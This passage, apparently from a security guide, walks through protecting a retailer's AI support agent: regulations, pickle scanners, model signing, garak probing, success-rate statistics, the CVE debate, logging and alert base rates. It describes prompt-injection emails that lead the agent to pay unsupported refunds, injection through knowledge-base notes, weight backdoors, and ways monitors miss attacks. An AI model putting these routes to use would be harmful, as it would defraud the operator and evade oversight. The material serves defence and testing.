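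Some of a company's policy comes from existing standards, laws and frameworks. The table below uses "must" for requirements in ETSI's standard, which the standard marks with "shall", and "should" for its recommendations. The columns for the EU's AI Act cover Article 15, on high-risk AI systems, and Article 55, on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The last column roughly matches each component to the broad functions of two American frameworks, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). NIST is basing the Cyber AI Profile on the CSF.

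| Component | ETSI EN 304 223 | AI Act, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 55 | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Must analyse threats, and again when settings change; should cover poisoning, model inversion and membership inference | Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks | Must assess and mitigate systemic risks | AI RMF: Map. CSF: Identify |
| Policy | Must justify poorly secured components in writing; must publish a policy for outsiders who report vulnerabilities | Nothing specific; other articles cover risk and quality management | Must document adversarial testing | Govern in both |
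| Vulnerability scanning | Must follow secure supply chain processes; must re-run evaluations on released models it intends to use | Where appropriate, measures against poisoned data and pre-trained components | Must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools | AI RMF: Measure. CSF: Identify |
| Monitoring and incident response | Must log system and user actions; must create, test and maintain an incident plan; should analyse the logs | Where appropriate, measures to detect attacks and respond to them | Must report serious incidents | AI RMF: Manage. CSF: Detect, Respond, Recover |
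| Red teaming | Must test before release; should use independent testers with relevant skills | Must resist attempts to exploit vulnerabilities; no testing method named | Must conduct adversarial testing | AI RMF: Measure. CSF: Identify |

ETSI requires an organisation to keep logs, but only recommends reading them and hiring independent testers. The provisions never mention red teaming by name, so a company could probably meet the testing requirement with a fixed set of hostile prompts. But developers who find a threat they can't resolve must inform whoever operates the system, and the operator must inform its users. The retailer adapted the model and runs it, so it is both developer and operator. It can't fully resolve prompt injection, so it would have to tell the people who use the agent about that threat.

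ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. European standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard partly to a British government code of practice, which the government plans to align with it. In a written answer to the UK Parliament in June 2026, the government pointed organisations to an implementation guide and said that work on a conformity assessment was still under way. Until assessors have an agreed method, companies' claims to meet the standard are hard to compare.

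The AI Act is law, but parts of it don't apply yet. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The postponed duties include the cybersecurity requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A high-risk system already on the market by its date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some older systems may never have to meet Article 15.

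Article 55 is in the chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of those models since 2 August 2026.

Neither article is likely to bind the retailer. Answering customers' emails and paying refunds are not among the high-risk areas that Legal 500 lists, and Article 55 applies to the companies that provide the largest models. If the retailer's model came from such a company, that company must have tested it adversarially, but those tests could not have covered a refund tool that the retailer added later.

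The American frameworks are voluntary. NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, and the document now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In July 2025 the White House asked for the removal of its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them would barely affect the framework's use in security.

The Cyber AI Profile is less settled. After comments on the preliminary draft closed, NIST held three working sessions in April and May 2026, and in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The name changed after a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity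 Framework for AI* suggests that regulators may use the profile as a benchmark for diligence, so a company may have reasons to follow it even though it doesn't have to.

Banks face closer supervision. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, including in payments and customer service. Its headings include permitted use, accountability, testing, audit records and independent challenge. A bank running the same support agent would need to have its release records ready for examiners as well as its own managers.

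### How many organisations have a formal programme

The SANS survey, published in July 2026, gives some evidence of how widespread such rules are. SANS surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners and, separately, 57 senior security leaders. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk management programme, compared with 36 per cent of practitioners. Another 43 per cent of practitioners said their organisation was in the early stages of developing AI governance policies. The share of practitioners reporting a formal programme rose only from 35 to 36 per cent in a year, while the share of security teams with a governance role rose from 68 to 76 per cent.

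Bromiley stresses that both groups answered an identically worded question, and he calls the 14-point gap "a real perception difference". He suggests that either the programmes exist mainly on paper, or leaders and practitioners mean different things by "formal".

Identical wording rules out only one source of error. The leaders were a separate group, and SANS does not report matching them with practitioners from the same organisations. A company large enough to employ a chief information security officer may also be more likely to have a formal programme, so both groups could be describing their own employers correctly. Measuring a difference in perception requires asking leaders and staff at the same companies.

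The group of leaders is also small, at 57 people, and a few of them probably skipped the question, because no whole number out of 57 rounds to the reported 50 per cent. Even if both groups were random samples, the usual margin of error on the gap would be about 14 points either way, so the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large as reported.

Bromiley also takes the leaders' answers as a sign of confusion. Fifty per cent said they had a formal programme and 44 per cent said they were in the early stages of writing policy, and he concludes that some leaders claimed both. The published figures don't show this, because they add up to only 94 per cent. The practitioners' answers to the same question add up to 101 per cent after rounding, as one would expect if each person could choose only one answer.

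The survey is also of limited use here because it asked about formal AI risk programmes, which may deal mostly with privacy, bias or suppliers and include no release gate. A company without such a programme may still routinely block pickle files. All 536 practitioners worked at organisations that were using AI or planning to. SANS Institute (2026) discloses that the sponsors included Google, Microsoft and many companies that sell security products, and SANS itself sells training. This is a reason to be careful with recommendations based on the answers, though it doesn't make the answers false.

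### Paperwork and authority

Critics complain that security policy produces documents and leaves systems as exposed as before. One respondent to the SANS survey described the job as "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore." The survey's supplier figures give this complaint some support. Sixty-nine per cent of organisations ran AI-specific assessments of third parties, yet 47 per cent of the same group also trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit. Bromiley infers that many of the assessments are form-filling. Companies may instead be assessing the vendors that matter most and trusting the rest, but the share that trusts vendors without an audit was up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

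Another complaint is that approvals go out of date, as threat models do. ETSI (2026) made this argument when it launched a method for continuous automated assessment, saying that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for AI systems that are updated and retrained. If a company sends the agent through its gate once and then adds tools to it, the signed approval describes an earlier version of the agent.

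Without policy, nobody has the authority to act on what the other components find. Suppose the retailer's red team finds a way past the returns check two days before launch. The testers can write a report, but the product manager controls the launch date, and the engineer who could fix the check has other work. A rule that the security lead may hold the release settles in advance who decides. It also spares the security lead from having to argue with a colleague each time.

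This reply is convincing for companies where the people who want the launch aren't the ones who would bear the loss. It is weaker for a firm of six, whose owner can say no. It also defends only the rules that give somebody power over a release or a repair, which may be a small part of a long policy document. Bromiley argues that a programme governs little in practice if the people doing the work can't see it. This is true of rules that people have to remember, but a check that blocks uploads containing pickle files enforces the policy even on engineers who have never read it.

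The survey can't settle the dispute because it counts programmes without comparing breaches at companies with and without them. A company can learn more from its own records, which can show, for example, how many releases the gate has delayed, how many exceptions have stayed in force past their expiry dates, and how long serious findings stay open. If the retailer's gate has stopped nothing in two years, the engineers may be very careful, or the managers may be approving releases without checking them. The retailer could find out which by submitting a harmless test file that contains a pickle and checking whether the store rejects it.

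## Vulnerability scanning of files, infrastructure and models

The pickle check on the retailer's model store is an artefact scan, so anyone who scans the same file with the same tool and the same list gets the same result. Model probing gives an estimate. If a tool sends the support agent 300 hostile emails and none produces a refund, the retailer has learnt roughly how often those emails work, but the next run could turn out differently. A dashboard that shows both results as green ticks makes them look equally certain.

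### Packages and servers

A dependency scanner lists the software packages on a machine, with their versions, and compares them with public records of known flaws. Many of those records carry a CVE identifier, a unique number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. In August 2025, NVIDIA published bulletins on flaws in several of its AI tools, including NeMo and Megatron LM, which developers use to train language models. NVIDIA rated the flaws "high", with a score of 7.8, according to heise's *Nvidia plugs security holes in AI software*. If the retailer's training machine has an affected version of NeMo, the scanner reports the flaw's CVE identifier and an engineer installs the update.

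This works only if the scanner can match the record to the right product. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make the match difficult and lead to false positives. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because a company can know that a package has a flaw without knowing which models it trained or ran with that package. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposed inventory scheme for AI systems, records those links. With such an inventory, the retailer could check whether its production model came from a machine with the flawed version.

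A server scanner connects to the machines on a network and records which services respond and whether they require a login. It would catch the open Jupyter and MLflow servers that NVIDIA's team worries about, if it runs while they are up. If a data scientist starts a server for four hours, a single scan at a random time that week has a 4 in 168 chance (about 2 per cent) of finding it. Google scans continuously, and Grzelak and colleagues list storage, code repositories and the systems for AI data, training and testing among the scan targets.

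### How a pickle scanner works

When Python loads a pickle, a small interpreter runs the instructions in the file. Some instructions create simple objects such as numbers and lists. Others import a function by name from Python or an installed package, or call an imported function. Many legitimate models need to import and call functions, for example to use a library function that reads the weights into the right kind of object. An attacker can use the same instructions to import and call a function that runs system commands. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious pickles on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, have contained code to steal credentials and to give an outsider control of the victim's machine.

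A typical scanner reads a model file's instructions without running them. It lists every function that the file would import and compares the names with a list of forbidden functions. For example, if a file imports two functions that rebuild arrays of weights and one that runs a system command, the scanner finds the third on the forbidden list, and the model store rejects the file.

That scanner uses a denylist, which blocks a file from importing the listed functions and allows all others. Python and its packages contain too many functions for anyone to identify every dangerous one, so a denylist is always incomplete. An allowlist lets a file import only the listed functions. Its most common error is blocking a harmless model that uses an unlisted function.

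PyTorch's "weights-only unpickler", the default since version 2.6, applies an allowlist while it loads a file. This is stronger than scanning the file and then loading it without restrictions, but it is also more annoying when it refuses a model someone needs. Kellas and colleagues found that the maintainers of flair, a popular text-processing library, had switched the protection off so that their models would load.

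Safetensors needs no list, because the format has no instructions for importing or calling functions. Hugging Face released it in September 2022, and independent auditors have since examined its security. Even so, when Kellas and colleagues surveyed repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, 44.9 per cent contained a pickle and 21 per cent offered models only as pickles.

Repositories that contain safer files can also contain pickle files. Developers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old pickle version in the repository, and people who adapt a model sometimes publish their training settings in an extra pickle file. The retailer therefore needs to scan every file it downloads, including those that don't contain weights.

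### Denylists and allowlists compared

Kellas and colleagues compared four tools on 84 malicious pickle models and 252 apparently harmless ones from Hugging Face. ModelScan reads the file and checks it against a denylist. ModelTracer loads the file, records its behaviour, and checks that behaviour against a denylist. The weights-only unpickler uses one fixed allowlist. PickleBall, the team's own tool, analyses the source code of the library that goes with a model and builds an allowlist of the functions such a model should need.

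| Tool | Method | Malicious files stopped (of 84) | Harmless files wrongly refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist, file not run | 75 (89.3%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Denylist, file run under observation | 44 (52.4%) | 0 |
| Weights-only unpickler | Fixed allowlist | 84 (100%) | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Allowlist made for each library | 84 (100%) | 51 (20.2%) |

Five of ModelScan's nine misses involved functions that were not on its denylist. Its false alarm count is uncertain because the paper's table lists 16, but one sentence in the paper gives the number as zero.

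The malicious files are probably easier to detect than a random sample would be. Two scanning projects, one of which produced ModelTracer, had already found 82 of them on Hugging Face. The collection is unlikely to include files that no scanner has ever caught, so the two denylist tools may miss more in practice than they did here. The researchers made the other two files to get past scanners, but these account for at most two of each tool's misses.

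The number of refusals depends heavily on which libraries are in the sample. The weights-only unpickler loaded every model from 12 of the 16 libraries. All 95 harmless models that it refused came from the other four, and 51 of them came from a single image-recognition library. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, 15.4 per cent had at least one model that the unpickler would refuse, so a company is likely to see fewer refusals than the table suggests.

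PickleBall did well in a test that its own makers designed. They had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them. They also acknowledge that an attacker might be able to do harm using only permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack.

False alarms matter more when malicious files are rare. If one downloaded file in a thousand were malicious, then at ModelScan's measured rates an engineer who investigated every alert would check about 71 harmless files for each malicious one, and would be tempted to dismiss alerts without checking them. The retailer avoids most of these false alarms in production because it bans all pickle files there, so the scanner only has to detect whether a file is a pickle. On the separate machine where engineers convert downloaded models, a restricted loader is the better choice, because refusing a harmless file only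 wastes some working time, while loading a malicious one could compromise the machine.

None of the four tools examines what the weights do. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors in the weights from their threat model. A Safetensors file can pass all these checks and still contain a model that approves any refund request with a certain phrase in it.

### Signing a model

Model signing addresses a different risk, that someone has changed or swapped a file after its maker released it. The maker computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is unchanged and that the signature came from that private key. TAIBOM applies this separately to the training code, the code that runs the model, the weights and the configuration, so a failed check also shows which part changed.

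If an intruder replaces the weights in the retailer's model store, the signature check fails unless the intruder also has the private key. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the model is safe, that its training data were clean or that its maker is honest. A maker who plants a backdoor can still sign the model. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the retailer has to check the version too.

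Converting a model changes the file, so the maker's signature no longer matches. The retailer should verify the signature on the download, convert and scan the model, and then sign the new file with its own key. Its production servers can then reject any file without that second signature, though how much protection this gives depends on what the retailer's engineers checked before signing.

### Probing a running model

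The best-documented open-source tool for model probing is garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit). In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare the tool to Nmap, which finds services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses.

In garak, the generator is whatever produces the text under test, whether a bare model, a commercial service or a complete application. A probe is a collection of prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, and a detector scores the replies. An optional component called a buff varies the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them. Garak logs every prompt, reply and score, and keeps a separate log of the prompts that appear to have exposed a weakness.

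One probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, since an attacker could register an invented name and wait for developers to install the package. The detector can check whether a package exists by looking up its name in the public package index. Other failures are harder to detect. Some detectors search the reply for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken", and others use a machine learning classifier to judge whether the reply is, for example, toxic or misleading.

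Most of garak's probes follow a set plan, which Derczynski and colleagues admit can make an audit brittle. They therefore include a probe in which a second model talks to the target and bases each new message on the target's replies. Under the narrower definition of red teaming, this probe is a small red-teaming tool inside a scanner.

The retailer should probe a test copy of the whole agent, because the model alone has no refund tool to misuse. An engineer can write a generator that puts each prompt in an email, delivers it to the test copy, and returns the reply with a record of the tool calls. The test copy uses a dummy payment system. The detector counts an attack as successful if the agent makes an unsupported payment, which is also the result that stops a release.

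The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Suppose the retailer sends 20 different emails 50 times each, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 2 per cent. This average for the whole probe can hide a much more effective email. If all 20 successes came from the same email, that email works 40 per cent of the time, and an attacker who knows this will use only that one.

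### What a success rate can tell you

A run with no successes puts an upper bound on the success rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If an email works with probability *p* each time, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. A clean run of 300 therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be much lower.

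After a clean run, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the upper bound on the success rate. The retailer would need about 3,000 trials of the same email without a success to bring that bound down to 0.1 per cent. If three of 300 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 1 per cent, but the upper bound is about 2.6 per cent.

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.1 per cent cuts this to about 10 per cent, but an attacker who can send 1,000 emails still has about a 63 per cent chance. Limiting how many refund requests one customer can send may protect the retailer as much as training the model better.

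The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, which isn't true of an adaptive attacker who learns from the replies. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 20 emails have a 1 per cent chance each, and the attacker learns enough from the refusals to raise the chance to 5 per cent for each of the next 80. The probability of at least one success is then nearly 99 per cent. A real attacker might learn nothing or might find something that works every time, and the retailer can't determine which from a test of 300 fixed emails.

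The trials in a tester's own run can also fail to be independent. If the test copy always gives the same reply to the same email, sending that email 300 times amounts to one trial. Three hundred emails made by changing the names in 20 templates are closer to 20 pieces of evidence than to 300. Once developers have adjusted the agent until it passes a particular set of prompts, its score on that set is weak evidence of how it will handle other prompts. Derczynski and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks lose value as defenders work to score well on known attacks.

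Detector errors distort the rate further. Suppose an attack works 1 per cent of the time, and the detector catches 90 per cent of successes but also marks 2 per cent of failures as successes. The recorded rate will be 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9 per cent, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes will be false. A person can find the false successes by reading the log of recorded successes. Missed successes are harder to find because they are scattered among the replies marked as failures. If the detector catches half of the successes, 300 attempts with no recorded success put the upper bound on the true rate at about 2 per cent instead of 1.

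Using another language model as the detector helps when replies are hard to classify by keywords, but Grzelak and colleagues warn that hostile text can pass through the tested model and influence the second model too. The retailer doesn't need a model to check refunds, because the dummy payment system records what the agent tried to pay. To detect leaks of personal details, it can add invented customers to the test data and search the replies for their addresses. This search would still miss a reply that describes an address without quoting it.

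### The dispute over CVE numbers

A dependency scanner relies on the CVE system for its list of known vulnerabilities. Model probing has no equivalent, and security specialists disagree about whether weaknesses in models should also get CVE numbers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), these numbers are meant to let different parties be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability.

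NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (September 2025) proposes two tests for whether a flaw in a model should get a CVE number. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and the problem must be specific enough to that model that a number would help its users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks flaws in models almost always fail both tests. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it or fool it, so a number would give users no information beyond the fact that models are open to known kinds of attack.

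NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the flaw is in the application that passes on the attacker's query. Likewise, if a pickle runs malicious code, the CVE number belongs to the software that loads the file. NVIDIA allows one exception, for weights deliberately backdoored through poisoned training data, because a company can look for that specific file and remove it.

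The comparison is weaker for prompt injection, for which David C sees no equivalent of parameterised queries. A developer who receives a CVE for it can limit what an injected instruction does, but can't make the model immune. This doesn't refute NVIDIA, since the application still has to limit the damage, but "fix the application" overstates what the developer can do.

*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) is an early exploration of what would happen if flaws in ML algorithms and models received CVE numbers. It came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and two of its four authors worked in the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle newly found flaws. The paper notes that academic researchers knew the flaws well but had no clear way of telling the people who ran the systems.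 A CVE number would give both groups a common reference. *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, argues more bluntly that the lack of such identifiers delays fixes.

Reporting AI flaws is awkward without a shared system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, used different categories and mostly lacked fields for the exact version of a model or how the reporter had accessed the model. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to report it to each company, because recipients don't pass reports on by default. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36 per cent had no channel for disclosing vulnerabilities.

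The two sides differ most over flaws that affect many models at once. NVIDIA sees this breadth as a reason not to give a flaw a CVE number, while Longpre and colleagues argue that shared reporting matters most for such flaws. People need to hear about them, but if one had a CVE number, the retailer's scanner might flag every language model the retailer could buy, and no update would clear the alert.

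In practice, prompt injection flaws in applications are largely treated as software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CWE 1427* page, on the class of weakness that covers prompt injection, includes a CVE for GitLab, a software development platform. The flaw could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, and the record lists the affected versions. The page for the same class in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 vulnerabilities.

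The CVE Program has been slower to decide about models. Its AI working group surveyed members on which cases should get a CVE number and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook, and it told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The programme also has a practical reason to be cautious, because participants at its 2026 forum were already struggling with a rising number of reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms produced with AI tools.

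Other identifiers could fill the gap. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) gives each entry its own number, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public entries, all from 2022 and 2023. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that developers number the safety hazards in their own systems until a central body exists, but notes that this risks overlapping numbers and confusion. FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets a researcher fill in one form and send a standard report to several developers, coordinators and databases.

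CVE numbers could reasonably go to flawed applications, flawed loading software and specific backdoored files, and general weaknesses could be left to something like FLARE-AI. A weakness in one version of a model that its developer removes in the next is harder to classify. It passes NVIDIA's second test because users can fix the problem by upgrading, but it passes the first only if producing forbidden output counts as a security failure. If the retailer were running that version, it would want its scanner to report the problem either way.

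### What scanning catches and what it misses

Scanners can check more than people can, and scans are cheap to repeat. The retailer can check every package on every server overnight. It can also rerun its 5,980 test emails whenever a developer edits the agent's standing instructions, for about £60 if each email costs a penny to process. If an edit raises one email's success rate from almost zero to 2 per cent, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one of 299 trials of that email will succeed. A person running these tests by hand would probably stop paying attention.

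Scans need to be repeated because their results go out of date. A package that was clean on Monday may have a known flaw on Tuesday, even if nobody has changed it, and a new model can fail prompts that the previous one resisted. Grzelak and colleagues add that handling common flaws automatically frees red teams to work on unusual attacks.

Scanners are poor at finding anything that nobody has already described. Backdoors are an extreme case. If the trigger is one particular string of eight letters, a fixed set of prompts will almost certainly miss it, because there are about 209 billion such strings. Scanners also tend to examine components separately, whereas an attacker can combine them. At the CVE Program's forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys pointed out that a weakness can become more serious when combined with others.

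The retailer's threat model includes one such combination, in which an employee copies a customer's email into a note on a solved case. The email contains no malware, the knowledge base has no missing patch, and the model may have refused the same text when it arrived through the inbox. A scan of each part could find no problem, and the agent might still follow the email's instructions when it reads them in a note that looks like the company's own advice.

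## Monitoring and incident response

If the support agent starts following a customer's instructions from a solved-case note, the retailer can find out only from records of the running system. Grzelak and colleagues' detection and response function is for cases like this, where they assume an attack has already got past the existing controls. The retailer has to choose in advance what to record, because an investigator can't go back and log an email that arrived last month.

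### What to record

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists the fields that security staff need in the logs of an AI system. CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. The table below adapts its list to the support agent.

| Record | What the retailer stores | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | The time of each step, and one number shared by all steps for the same email | The order of events across the mail server, the agent and the payment system |
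| Identity | The sender's account, and the account the agent used for each tool | Whether the sender owned the order, and whose credentials made the payment |
| Input | The raw email with any hidden characters, and the standing instructions in force | Whether the sender included instructions for the model |
| Retrieved documents | The exact version of every document the search returned | Whether the instructions came from the knowledge base, and who else's email led to the same document |
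| Model version | A hash of the weights, and the settings | Whether the behaviour began with an update, or someone swapped the model |
| Output | The model's raw text | What the customer read, and whether it included another customer's details |
| Tool calls | The tool, order number, amount and result | What the agent did, and how much money left |

Logging only the title of a retrieved note is not enough, because support staff edit the knowledge base every week and an investigator who opens the note later might find nothing wrong with the current text. Comparing logs from different systems also helps. If the payment system shows a refund from the agent's account but the agent's log has no matching tool call, somebody else is probably using the agent's credentials.

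The records contain the text the model was given when it paid a refund, but they don't identify which part of that text led it to pay. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) treats this opacity as an inherent characteristic of AI. An investigator can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer is newly generated text and may have little to do with the original computation.

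Storing the logs of a system this size is cheap, but reading them all takes a lot of labour. If the agent handles 1,000,000 emails a month and each leaves 20 kilobytes of text, the log grows by 20 gigabytes a month, which would fit on a phone. At a minute per email, reading a month's log would take more than 100 full-time staff a month.

The privacy risk is harder to reduce. The log holds customers' names, addresses and complaints in one place, along with any health details they volunteer when returning a medical product. CoSAI recommends privacy controls for logged prompts and says it is best practice to set retention periods when designing the system. The retailer could keep the full text for six months on a separate server, and afterwards keep only the tool calls and a hash of each email. An investigator who obtains a copy of an old email can use the hash to confirm that the retailer received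 it, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. The retailer would therefore have only a partial record of an attack discovered after seven months.

CoSAI also advises organisations to track which user inputs end up in training data. If the retailer trains its next model on this year's conversations, an injected email could be among them, and deleting it from the log afterwards wouldn't remove its effect on the model's weights.

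### Forms of detection

Since nobody can read everything, the retailer needs ways to pick out the emails and actions that deserve attention.

The simplest kind of alert uses a fixed rule. For example, the retailer could raise an alert whenever one account receives a third refund within 30 days. Engineers can test this rule with a few made-up accounts, and it will always behave the same way. However, a fraudster can evade it by opening a new account for each claim.

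A trained classifier can catch attacks that nobody has written a rule for. Engineers train it on emails that people have labelled as injections or ordinary mail, and it then scores each new email. The retailer picks a threshold and examines every email that scores above it. But honest customers also write sentences that look like injections, such as "Please ignore my last email and refund the blue one instead". Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more attacks through.

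CoSAI lists language models among the possible classifiers. A language model may handle the example of the customer and the blue one better, but it is vulnerable to injection, as are the models that score probing results. CoSAI therefore says that language-model monitors need strong security controls of their own.

Anomaly detection compares current use with a record of normal use. CoSAI suggests watching the number of tokens in inputs and outputs, because unusual amounts may mean that someone is extracting data or trying to exhaust the system. If the agent's replies usually run to 200 tokens and one customer's suddenly run to 4,000, that customer may have got the agent to output its knowledge base. Anomaly detection can catch such an attack even if nobody has described it beforehand. But normal use also changes, and the retailer will see a surge of refunds every January. If an attacker starts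 small and increases slowly, the attack may also become part of the record of normal use.

The retailer can also plant decoys, which no honest user has a reason to touch. One kind, called a canary, can go inside a model file. The retailer can create a worthless pickle model with a tempting name, add a harmless instruction that contacts its monitoring server when someone loads the file, and leave it in a folder that no real job uses. If a thief copies and loads the file, the server receives the time and the thief's network address. The canary won't trigger if the thief uses a restricted loader or a machine with no internet connection. Similarly, the retailer can add an invented customer to the order records and treat any search for that customer as suspicious. Decoys produce few false alarms, but they miss any activity that doesn't touch them.

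People catch some things that automated methods miss. CoSAI recommends that staff review samples of high-risk operations and monitor user feedback. The first sign of a leak may well be a customer asking why the agent mentioned somebody else's order.

### Attacks and falling accuracy

Data scientists also monitor deployed models, but mostly to detect drift, a decline in accuracy as conditions change from those in the training data. Suppose the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60. The agent learnt from old conversations in which 30 days was the right answer, so it may keep refusing some returns made after 30 days, even with the new rule in the knowledge base. A detector for hostile emails would not catch this problem because no attacker is involved.

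Accuracy figures are just as poor at revealing attacks. If the agent handles 97 per cent of a million emails correctly, 100 successful attacks would lower its accuracy only to 96.99 per cent. An attacker who plants a backdoor also has reason to keep the model accurate on inputs without the trigger.

The two kinds of monitoring overlap when an attacker's material affects many customers. CoSAI notes that a large shift in a model's inputs or outputs could come from poisoning or from a change in its surroundings, so the data scientists who see the shift first shouldn't assume it is innocent. They can check whether it began with a model update or a new note in the knowledge base, and whether a few accounts profit from the errors. Without these checks, the retailer might apply the usual fix for drift, which is to retrain on recent data. If that data contains an attacker's emails, retraining would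 build the attack into the model.

The same staff may have to respond whether or not an incident involves an attacker. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes examples of both. In one, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer with no attacker involved. Another is EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft Copilot.

### Why most alerts are false

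Suppose that 100 of the agent's 1,000,000 monthly emails are attacks. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 emails, so it raises 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones. Only 0.9 per cent of the alerts are real, even though the classifier is right about 99 per cent of all emails. This base-rate problem also affected the pickle scanner, because malicious files are rare.

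The retailer could add a second check after the classifier. Suppose this check keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the classifier's.

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Classifier, then second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% | 15 hours |

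The second check reduces the alerts to about 186. It also raises the number of missed attacks from 5 to about 14.

Without the second check, the retailer would need more than five full-time reviewers, who would see about 105 false alarms for each real attack. If each attack is an attempt to steal £60 and a reviewer costs £20 an hour, the retailer would spend about £16,800 to prevent £5,700 of fraud. With the second check, it would spend about £310 to prevent £5,130. These sums would change if an attack could expose customers' details, because that harm may be far greater than £60.

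The classifier is still useful on its own. Reviewers would find one attack on average in 10,094 randomly chosen emails, but they find 95 in the same number of alerts.

Review takes only fifteen hours a month, but attacks can happen at any time and a refund goes out within seconds. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks. The retailer can avoid most of this expense by automatically holding a flagged payment until someone reviews it the next morning.

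That form of automatic blocking is acceptable because it is mild. If the retailer rejected every email the classifier flagged, without a second check, it would turn away 9,999 honest requests to stop 95 attacks. Even after the second check, it would reject slightly more honest requests than attacks. An honest customer can put up with a refund that arrives a day late, but closing their account is much harder to excuse, so a person should make that decision.

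This assumes that the two checks make independent errors. A second classifier trained on the same emails would probably also wrongly flag the customer who wrote "ignore my last email". If it kept 30 per cent of the false alerts instead of 1 per cent, about 3,085 alerts would remain and fewer than 3 per cent would be real. A better second check would examine different evidence, such as whether the agent tried to make a payment that the returns record doesn't support.

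The share of alerts that are real also depends on how many attacks there are. If a trick spreads online and the number of attacks rises from 100 to 10,000 a month, nearly half of the same classifier's alerts will be real. Staff who have learnt over several quiet months to expect false alerts will be slow to notice. The retailer doesn't know the true number of attacks, because it misses some, but it can estimate its catch rate by planting attacks itself, as red teams do when they test detection.

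### From alert to repair

One night, the retailer's automatic comparison of refunds with warehouse records flags six payments. In each case the customer returned a £5 item and received £95 for the whole order. The payment check had confirmed that the customer had returned something from the order, but it hadn't compared the amounts.

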